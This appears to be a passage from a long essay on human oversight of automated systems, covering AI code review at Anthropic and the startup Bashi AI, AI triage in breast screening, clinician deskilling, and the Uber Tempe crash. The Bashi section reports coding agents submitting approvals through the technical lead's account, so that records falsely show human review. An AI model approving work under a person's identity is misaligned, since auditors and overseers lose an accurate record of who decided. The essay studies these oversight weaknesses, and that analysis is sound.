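*Bring Receipts* (Grebenyuk, 2026) puts more weight on evidence that a person can check quickly. Grebenyuk's agents must reproduce a bug before fixing it, then supply screenshots from before and after, or a test that fails without the fix. They also review each change before submitting it. Since he added that step, the repository's automatic reviewer has flagged 1 of 11 changes, down from 10 of 23. The numbers are small, and a fall is expected when two similar reviewers read the same code in turn. It is little evidence about the bugs that both miss. A screenshot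 of the working program is useful partly because it doesn't depend on either reviewer's opinion.

### Who still understands the program

Code review also spreads knowledge of the program through the team. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review*, an essay published four months before the team's post, that engineers used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes. Nobody had to plan this, because experienced engineers could read code faster than their colleagues could write it, but agents now write code much faster than people can read it.

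According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody needs a complete mental model of the program. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, interprets this to mean that Claude can explain any part of the code when someone needs it. The commentary objects that managing without a complete model most of the time doesn't mean never needing one. It also asks how engineers would notice a confident but wrong explanation if Claude wrote both the code and the explanation.

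The team is probably right about a complete model. In most large programs written by hand, each engineer knew a few parts well and relied on colleagues for the rest. The risk is that no engineer will know some parts of the program. An engineer with a rough picture of the program can tell when an explanation doesn't fit and ask a better question, while one without any picture has to accept the explanation or read the code from the beginning, possibly during an outage.

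One Anthropic employee quoted in the June report described days when everything works well and others when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is one person's account, but it resembles what Bainbridge feared for plant operators who have to take over in an emergency.

According to Osmani, how much shared understanding a team needs also depends on how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will be in use, and how many people have to understand it. A developer building a temporary tool alone can do without most of that understanding. Claude Code requires more of it because many people depend on the program, it has to keep working for years, and a large team maintains it.

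The team makes the person who merges a change responsible for it, under the rule "You land it, you own it". This gives them a reason to learn what the change does, but no extra time to do so. The team measures approvals, comments, waiting time, reverts and incidents, which could all stay steady while engineers gradually came to understand less of the code. A simple check would be to ask engineers, before they consult Claude, how a recently changed part works, and compare their answers with the code. The team does not claim that the process is finished, and InfoQ reports that it acknowledges still lacking one control.

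### Claude Ship

Anthropic began selling more of this process in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, November 23, 2026) announced that Claude could review code changes, fix them, and approve those that a team's policy allows. Eight months earlier, the company had left every approval to people. Pogorelec's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) takes its title from Claude's role as both author and reviewer.

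*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the three agents in the product. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward deals with problems after a developer submits a change, and Claude Approvals can approve the change. The last two are still in beta. Developers can also use the `/ship` command, even before an administrator has turned on any of the agents. Claude then saves the developer's pending work, submits it, reviews it and fixes the problems it judges to be valid. It keeps fixing failed tests and responding to comments for up to seven days.

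By default, the command reads comments only from the developer, people with permission to edit the repository, and Anthropic's own app, which makes it harder for a stranger to give it instructions. It won't save changes to files that look like passwords or other secrets, or to the files that contain its own rules, since an agent could otherwise loosen the standard for its own work. In public repositories, developers have to save all their changes themselves. In other repositories, the command saves all pending changes in the project, which Osmani says sometimes surprises people.

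Osmani writes that people remain the architects of the process because they decide what to build and set the standard for merging. With Claude Approvals, they set much of that standard in advance in a written policy, so they don't have to judge each change. However, a mistake in the policy affects every change it covers until somebody notices.

Customers also can't assume they will get the same results as the Claude Code team, which has feature flags, employees who try new code before customers do, engineers on call, and a reviewer tested against the team's past incidents. A company that turns on automatic approval without a quick way to undo mistakes would save human time but lack the team's means of limiting the damage.

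## Approvals on record that no person may have made

When a company lets Claude approve code changes under a written policy, everyone involved can know that software gave the approval. But an agent can also approve a change through a person's account, and the record then looks the same as if that person had read the code and approved it.

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so in the autumn of 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outside accountants report on a company's controls over its systems and data. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how Adam Manji, the company's technical lead, tried to establish who had approved each change to the product and could not tell for many of them.

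The company was relying on separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. If one clerk enters a payment and another releases it, a mistake has to get past both of them and a theft needs both to agree. In software, this usually means that the author of a change cannot also approve it. GitHub enforces this by comparing accounts, so the control works only if a different person is behind each account.

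Bashi AI's rule took full effect on October 3. A change could enter the main version of the product only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required automatic tests had passed. If anyone altered the change after the approval, GitHub cancelled the approval.

### One account, many agents

The company had three engineers, Manji and two others, who wrote and reviewed code. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once and gave them different jobs. One session kept the list of work, wrote instructions for other sessions and merged finished changes. Another reviewed his colleagues' changes, drafted his messages and passed on approvals. The rest each built a feature or handled a data task, and could start helpers. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions all used his login, which could submit, approve and merge changes and alter the rules that protected the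 main version.

Suppose another engineer submitted a change, and Manji's reviewing session read it, checked that the tests had passed on that exact version, and submitted an approval through his account. This would satisfy the rule, because the account did not belong to the change's author. Manji might have read the change himself and told the session to approve it. He might have accepted the session's recommendation without reading the code, or left the whole decision to the session. In each case, GitHub would record an approval by Manji.

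### Matching approvals to agent sessions

The study covers all 786 changes that the company merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. GitHub's records gave the account, version and time for each approval and merge. Manji searched the saved transcripts of about 2,240 sessions for commands that approved or merged a change, and matched each command to an event that followed it on GitHub within ten minutes, or within four hours if the command was in a script that waited for tests. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the saved ones went back only to September 14, but they covered the whole period under the rule.

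He checked 15 of the approval matches by hand and all were right, though a sample that small is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 18%. Of 15 merge matches, 14 were right. The other credited a merge to an agent's command that had stopped early, when a later agent command had done it. Confusing two agent commands in this way would not attribute a person's action to an agent.

Agents had a part in about 657 of the 786 changes, judging by markers in the changes and by which account submitted them. Between September 28, when the team started working under the rule, and October 16, Manji's account approved 86 changes by his colleagues, and every one of those approvals was submitted by an agent. Some merges bypassed the rule before October 3. From then on, all 263 merges into the main version satisfied it, not counting a bot's routine updates.

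| Account that submitted the change | Account that approved it | Merges from October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's | One of the other engineers' | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's | Manji's, through an agent | 71 |
| **Total** | | **263** |

The 71 merges are 27% of the total but 91% of the 78 changes submitted from the engineers' accounts. Manji's agents were therefore reviewing almost everything the engineers submitted, and the engineers were in turn reviewing the agents' work. At least 57 of the 71 changes carried markers showing that an agent had helped to write them. An agent also submitted the approval for each of these, though GitHub records them as one person's work approved by another. By October 16, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

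A person may have decided on some of these 71 changes. Manji says that some of his account's approvals relayed decisions he had made, and that he left others to sessions he had told to look for faults. He didn't record which were which, and nobody can now find out. This admission is quite credible, because it would have been easier to tell an auditor that he had made every decision himself.

The other 192 approvals came from the engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from their computers, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of those as well.

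The study covers only three people and one product, and the rule had been in full force for just two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to write down and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. The records and transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the count. The 27% mostly reflects how Manji arranged his sessions. The figure could be zero at a company whose agents had their own accounts, and close to 100% at one where everybody worked as he did.

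His main finding depends much less on the numbers, because one well-documented case is enough to show that an ordinary approval on GitHub can come from an agent without any sign of it in the record. The same can happen at any company whose agents use its employees' logins.

### When the engineers' own review mattered

Manji also asked his two colleagues, whom he calls E1 and E2, how they reviewed changes. On a five-point scale for whether they read and understood every changed line of agents' work, E1 answered 3 and E2 answered 4. E1 has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks the agents' findings, reads the text that will go out under E1's name and decides whether to block the change. E1 described the effort as moving "away from reading code and more towards decisions".

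The engineers may not have had time to read every change. A typical change from the period, which Manji uses as an example, had 922 changed lines. At a hypothetical 20 lines a minute, reading it would take 46 minutes. In a period with ten working days, 192 merged changes were approved from the two engineers' accounts, or nearly ten per account per working day. If most were about that size, reading them all would have taken each engineer more than seven hours a day, and both also had their own code to write.

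Both engineers said their review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. E1 ran one agent-built change five times, and a test failed in three of the runs although the automatic tests had passed. E1 said the automatic tests had been "green by luck", and the team fixed the problem before merging. E2 found review worthwhile when trying boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often break, but it added little when E2 "read the diff on its own, like a model would". E1 also saw little value in approving a change again after an update that left its content the same. Under the rule, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals from September 28 because the change had been altered, and 29 of those alterations only brought the change up to date with the main version.

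These are the opinions of two people, given to their manager, who knew who had said what. But GitHub's records confirm parts of E1's account, and one episode shows that the record of an approval can be misleading even when a person has reviewed the work. On October 16, E1 approved two agent-built changes "with one precondition", which was that the team fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub does not process the text of an approval, so it counted both as unconditional. Manji's account merged both changes without the fix.

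### What the audit criterion requires

SOC 2 requires less than Bashi AI's rule did. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute that runs the scheme, sets out the criterion for changes, CC8.1, in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Under CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives. The criterion does not require two people to review each change, or even the approver to be a person. Bashi AI chose to offer approval by a second account as its evidence.

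Guidance on other criteria comes closer to requiring a person. Under this guidance, managers should separate incompatible duties, or find an alternative control where that isn't practical, and competent personnel with enough authority should carry out controls "with diligence and continuing focus". These are "points of focus", which illustrate the criteria. A later revision changed some of them but not the criteria, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that a company does not have to meet every point of focus.

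So it is far from certain that agents' approvals would fail the audit. The more immediate problem is accuracy, because an auditor who reads 43 approvals by the technical lead will assume that the technical lead made 43 decisions. Manji rightly plans to disclose the agents' role in his description to the auditor, but no auditor has yet assessed the arrangement.

Financial auditors have faced a similar question about managers who sign off reports. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warns that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. It says auditors should find out what steps the reviewer took, what the reviewer concluded and whether anyone corrected the problems. In its worked example, the auditor repeats the reviewer's analysis for a few selected cases and compares the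 results. The alert also warns against inferring that a control works because nobody found errors in the accounts.

The alert does not cover SOC 2, but the same test would suit code review. An auditor could pick ten of the 43 changes, have an independent engineer review them, and compare the findings with whatever Manji or his agents found. For approvals that Manji left to a session, the best evidence would be the transcript, if somebody had saved it before the 30 days ended.

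### What the EU requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. The article names one psychological hazard, automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it.

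According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover Bashi AI's coding agents. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight sensitive areas, and software development is not among them. Article 14 is useful here because it describes what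 oversight involves more fully than the audit criterion does.

Most of the article concerns what overseers are able to do. An overseer could have the training, the authority and a working stop button, and still approve everything without looking. Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, since telling Mackworth's observers that their task was important helped them little.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, though the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work. The European Commission's *Article 12* page adds that the logs of these systems must identify the people who verified the match. The logging rule does not require overseers' names for other high-risk systems. Even for biometric matches,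 a log entry made through a borrowed login would have the same weakness as Manji's approvals.

| What the rules ask for | What an approval on GitHub contains | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the change takes effect | The time, and the version approved | The approval is enough |
| A competent person with authority to decide | The name of an account | A login that no agent can use |
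| Understanding of the system and its output | Nothing | Tests the reviewer ran, which others can repeat |
| Resistance to automation bias | Nothing | The share of planted faults the reviewer catches |
| Power to override or stop the system | Nothing | Past refusals, and practice at stopping it |

Refusals are more informative than approvals, since a reviewer who objects has usually found a problem. From September 28, reviewers at Bashi AI asked for alterations to 18 of 344 changes, or 5.2%, compared with 2.7% before. But an agent can draft an objection as easily as an approval, so these figures don't measure how closely people read the changes.

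### Recording the decision as well as the account

Manji mainly proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals. Separate accounts are not enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an agent submit a change also lets it submit a review. The company would also need a list of required approvers that contains only people, and to keep those people's logins away from agents. Only people should be able to change the protection settings. A record of a person's decision proves nothing if an agent can write it, so people have to submit their decisions through a channel that agents can't use.

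He also wants teams to state what an approval means. For E1, it means having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. That is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't require reading every line. Reviewers whose approval depends on conditions should request changes instead of approving, and managers should periodically ask reviewers what they read and what they took on trust.

Telling agents not to exceed their authority is a poor substitute for these measures. Of 45 standing corrections that the team wrote for its agents in September and October, only three had full technical enforcement and 35 existed only as text. Most of Manji's proposals are untested. Three days after the study period ended, his agents were still using his account, although he planned to change this before the audit.

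A login that only a person can use would show that a person gave an approval, but not that they had read anything first. Testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment approved most of the dangerous commands themselves. Requiring such a login would also bring back the queue for human review. If Manji had to read all 71 changes himself, at 46 minutes each, he would spend more than five hours of every working day on them.

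A team without those hours could let agents approve routine changes under the agents' own names and have people approve the rest. GitHub has allowed this since September 2026, when its Copilot reviewer could first give approvals that count towards a project's requirement. The team would have fewer human approvals to show an auditor, but each would be much more likely to involve a human decision.

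## Breast screening with one human reader instead of two

Meta and Anthropic removed human reviewers from some code changes and looked for harm afterwards. In breast screening, Swedish researchers randomly assigned women either to the usual two human readers or to a system that used one in most cases. They followed the women for two years and counted the cancers each arrangement had missed.

### Why two radiologists read each scan

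An early cancer can be hard to see on a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram because the second may catch what the first overlooks, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany the two work independently, and a conference may have to settle their disagreements, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The aim is high sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds.

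A second reader doubles the labour, and nearly all the readings are of women who don't have cancer. Standard reading in the Swedish trial found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. With two readings per woman, that is about 400 readings for each cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) notes that many regions have too few breast radiologists while the number of scans keeps rising. The number is rising partly because recent guidelines extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies.

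When two radiologists read each woman's scan, a programme whose radiologists can make 200,000 readings a year can screen only 100,000 women, however many X-ray machines it buys. New radiologists take years to train, so reading each scan fewer times is the quicker way to screen more women.

### How the MASAI trial worked

Lund University's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place within Sweden's ordinary screening programme, which invites women aged 40 to 74. The analysis covered 105,934 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says a woman taking part would have noticed no difference, because all the changes came after the X-ray.

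In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, software first gave each scan a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software was Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, and scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist while those with high scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists, who still decided which women to call back for further tests.

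This is a milder form of risk-based routing than Meta's, since a human still read even the safest-looking scans. The number of readings fell by 44.2%, from two per woman to about 1.1. Roughly one scan in nine must therefore have gone to a second radiologist, ignoring any extra readings to settle disagreements.

If every reading took the same time, the same radiologists could read scans for 79% more women. The real gain is probably smaller, because the scans that still get two readers are likely to be slower to read, and radiologists also have to examine the women they call back.

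### What happened to the women

The researchers published their results in three stages, the last in *The Lancet* in 2026. The figures below come from Lund University and from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

| Outcome | AI group, one or two readers | Standard group, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
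| Women called back (first 80,033 women only) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women only) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Of those, invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Of those, large | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 29% rise in cancers found at screening is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the second reader mattered. The new system could find many slow-growing cancers that the old one overlooked and still miss some fast-growing ones that a second radiologist would have caught. Without that radiologist, nobody would notice these misses at the time of screening.

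Those misses show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Doctors find them through symptoms or other tests, so removing a reader can't hide them, but there is no equally good measure of missed errors in code.

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show only that the rate was not higher by more than a margin fixed in advance, and they did.

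That is a weaker guarantee about reading than it sounds, because most interval cancers are not reading mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, 82 of the scans showed nothing abnormal. The other 37, or 31%, showed a cancer that the first readers might have caught. If the proportion was similar in the Swedish trial, an 18% rise in interval cancers would mean nearly 60% more missed visible cancers. The trial does not rule that out, though its best estimate is a fall in interval cancers.

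The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Some were presumably caught years early, which is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

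*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next round of screening would help to settle the question, because if the software found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time.

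### Why random assignment matters here

Meta could not separate the effect of removing reviewers from the effect of choosing safe changes. MASAI assigned women at random to an AI group or a standard group, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. It then compared everyone assigned to the AI group, including the high-risk women who kept two readers, with everyone in the standard group.

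Like MASAI, other studies report that screening with AI finds more cancers. The European panel lists two without random assignment, with increases of 17% and 18%. But when a programme compares this year's results with last year's, the difference also reflects any changes in its machines, its staff and the women who attend.

MASAI removed a reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader marked images, and random assignment doesn't show which change produced the result. Losing the second radiologist may have done some harm that the marks more than made up for. The trial shows that one reader with this software did at least as well as two without it, but not that a second reader would add nothing when the software is used. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader, which worked better than ordinary double reading. A programme with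 plenty of radiologists might reasonably prefer that arrangement.

An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists further limits. MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity or evaluate cost-effectiveness. The results may not apply to a hospital with less experienced radiologists and different software.

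The trial also provides no direct evidence about scans that no person reads. A Norwegian study described by Yao and Chae comes closer. Its researchers ran AI on 30,724 past examinations and estimated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. When each scan starts with two readings, a cut of that size leaves at least 40% of scans with no human reader. But the study was retrospective. The software scored scans that people had already read, and its scores did not affect any woman's care.

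### When the software misleads the remaining reader

A single reader who works with AI has to notice when it is wrong. Several experiments suggest that this is hard.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

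| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, not to unaided readings, so part of each gap comes from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products, and no patient was at risk. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice, but it can't be used to estimate how many cancers they would miss in practice.

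Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, so one or two unusual people could account for much of the difference.

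For single reading, the more worrying error is a cancer that the AI fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

In a system like MASAI's, a single mistaken low score would leave a cancer with no helpful mark, a less alert reader and no second radiologist. If two unaided readers each catch 71% of such cancers independently, and either can flag a cancer, together they catch 92%, whereas one reader with AI would catch 39%. This gap is close to a worst case, because real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers and the researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors. MASAI's results include any misses of this kind that occurred in the trial. Since interval cancers did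 not rise noticeably, such misses must have been rare, or the software's help with other cancers must have outweighed them.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that triage, which sorts scans by risk, may also unconsciously change how much evidence a radiologist wants before calling a woman back. The low-risk group contains even fewer cancers than ordinary screening does, and people are more likely to miss a signal when it is rare.

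Warning people about this may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

### Detection rates after doctors got used to AI

MASAI measured how radiologists performed with AI available, but did not test how well they would read without it after years of use. The nearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. Across 44 randomised trials cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it.

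Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that four Polish centres did without the software after introducing it in late 2021. The study compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%) afterwards.

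This large drop is the closest thing to a measurement of the skill loss that Anthropic's engineers worried about. But it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and a lot else changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included. Busier doctors may have been more hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

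Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The drop also did not extend to the most important growths. Doctors found advanced adenomas at practically the same rate in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after. But the result is harder to dismiss because the later group had proportionally more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have gone up.

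The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall at several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were also surprised that rates fell further at centres where they had started higher. That is less surprising if some of those starting rates were high by chance, since such rates tend to fall back on their own.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. These results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding one. The Polish estimate for adenomas was a 31% fall. Inexperienced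 doctors improved while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they ended up about where they had started.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to waiting for prompts may look less carefully on days without them, then recover once they are gone for good. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps and had no comparison group, so ordinary learning over the same months could have hidden a loss of skill.

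Budzyń and colleagues raised a further problem that affects even randomised trials. If using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. This could apply to MASAI if radiologists who used the software also read for the standard group. There is little sign of this in the standard group's sensitivity of 73.8%, since Germany's double-reading programme found 70–72% of cancers in 2011–2016, although figures from the two countries are not strictly comparable. A trial that assigned radiologists as well as women to groups would be a better test.

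### Programmes considering one reader

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University, and Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, expects more to follow. She says adopting it mostly requires connecting the software to existing computer systems. Returning to double reading could be much harder, because a region that had cut its reading staff to match the lower workload would need 79% more readings, perhaps at short notice if the software failed.

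England is testing the change first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (November 23, 2026) reported a £10 million programme that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial, EDITH, will test at 30 sites whether software can replace the second human reader, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). It will include more than six times as many women as MASAI, so it could give a much more precise answer about interval cancers. But England screens women every three years, so the interval cancers of the last women to join may not all have appeared until about 2032.

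The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service is still only exploring AI. Its reasons are rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). If the shortage of radiographers limits how many women are screened, software that saves radiologists' time will do little to shorten the queue.

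## Supervising driverless cars from the seat and from a distance

A radiologist reading a mammogram alone can look at it for as long as necessary, but a person supervising a car may have two seconds to act. Companies have used two arrangements. In one, a person sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. In the other, the driver's seat is empty, and the software contacts a person elsewhere when it cannot determine what to do. The first arrangement depends on one person's attention, and the second depends on how many people are free when the software contacts them.

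### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had equipped the car, a Volvo, with its own sensors and software. The software did all the driving on a mapped route, while an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

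The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, pieced together the final seconds from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
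| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", either standing still or driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
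| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back emergency braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never predicted where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and started tracking her again as a new object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them and had trained for such encounters.

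Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

The delay probably mattered less than the limits on braking. The software capped both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking immediately within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The car was capable of braking much harder. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 73 feet from Herzberg, and full braking could have stopped it in about 68 feet, ignoring the time brakes take to engage.

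The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency and ran both systems together.

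### One operator instead of two

With the Volvo's system off, the operator was the last protection for anyone endangered by a software error. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. The company said this allowed it to run more test cars. The same staff could now run twice as many cars, so Uber had increased its throughput by halving the supervision of each car.

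The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. It also noted that a second person reminds the first of their responsibilities. Losing that reminder may have mattered more in this case, because the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which would have been difficult with a colleague in the next seat. The investigation did not compare crash rates with one and two operators, so the size of the effect is unknown.

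While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the same stretch of road on the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Such a driver would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly. When the operator looked up, the car was about 60 feet from her, and it would have taken about 66 feet to stop even with instant full braking.

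The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning she monitored the software too little because it seldom failed. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

The show started at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so an uneventful drive that evening cannot have made her complacent. Her inattention was not a vigilance decrement either, since she was distracted from the start. If complacency explains her behaviour, it had built up over earlier shifts. Starting a television show before setting off broke a rule, but she would probably not have done it in a car that she had to steer.

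Uber could have discovered the operator's phone use, because a camera facing her recorded every trip. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Others presumably broke it without being caught, and Uber had lost the most likely source of reports when it took the second person out of the car. Nobody had reported or reprimanded this operator, and she received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

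### How the Board divided the causes

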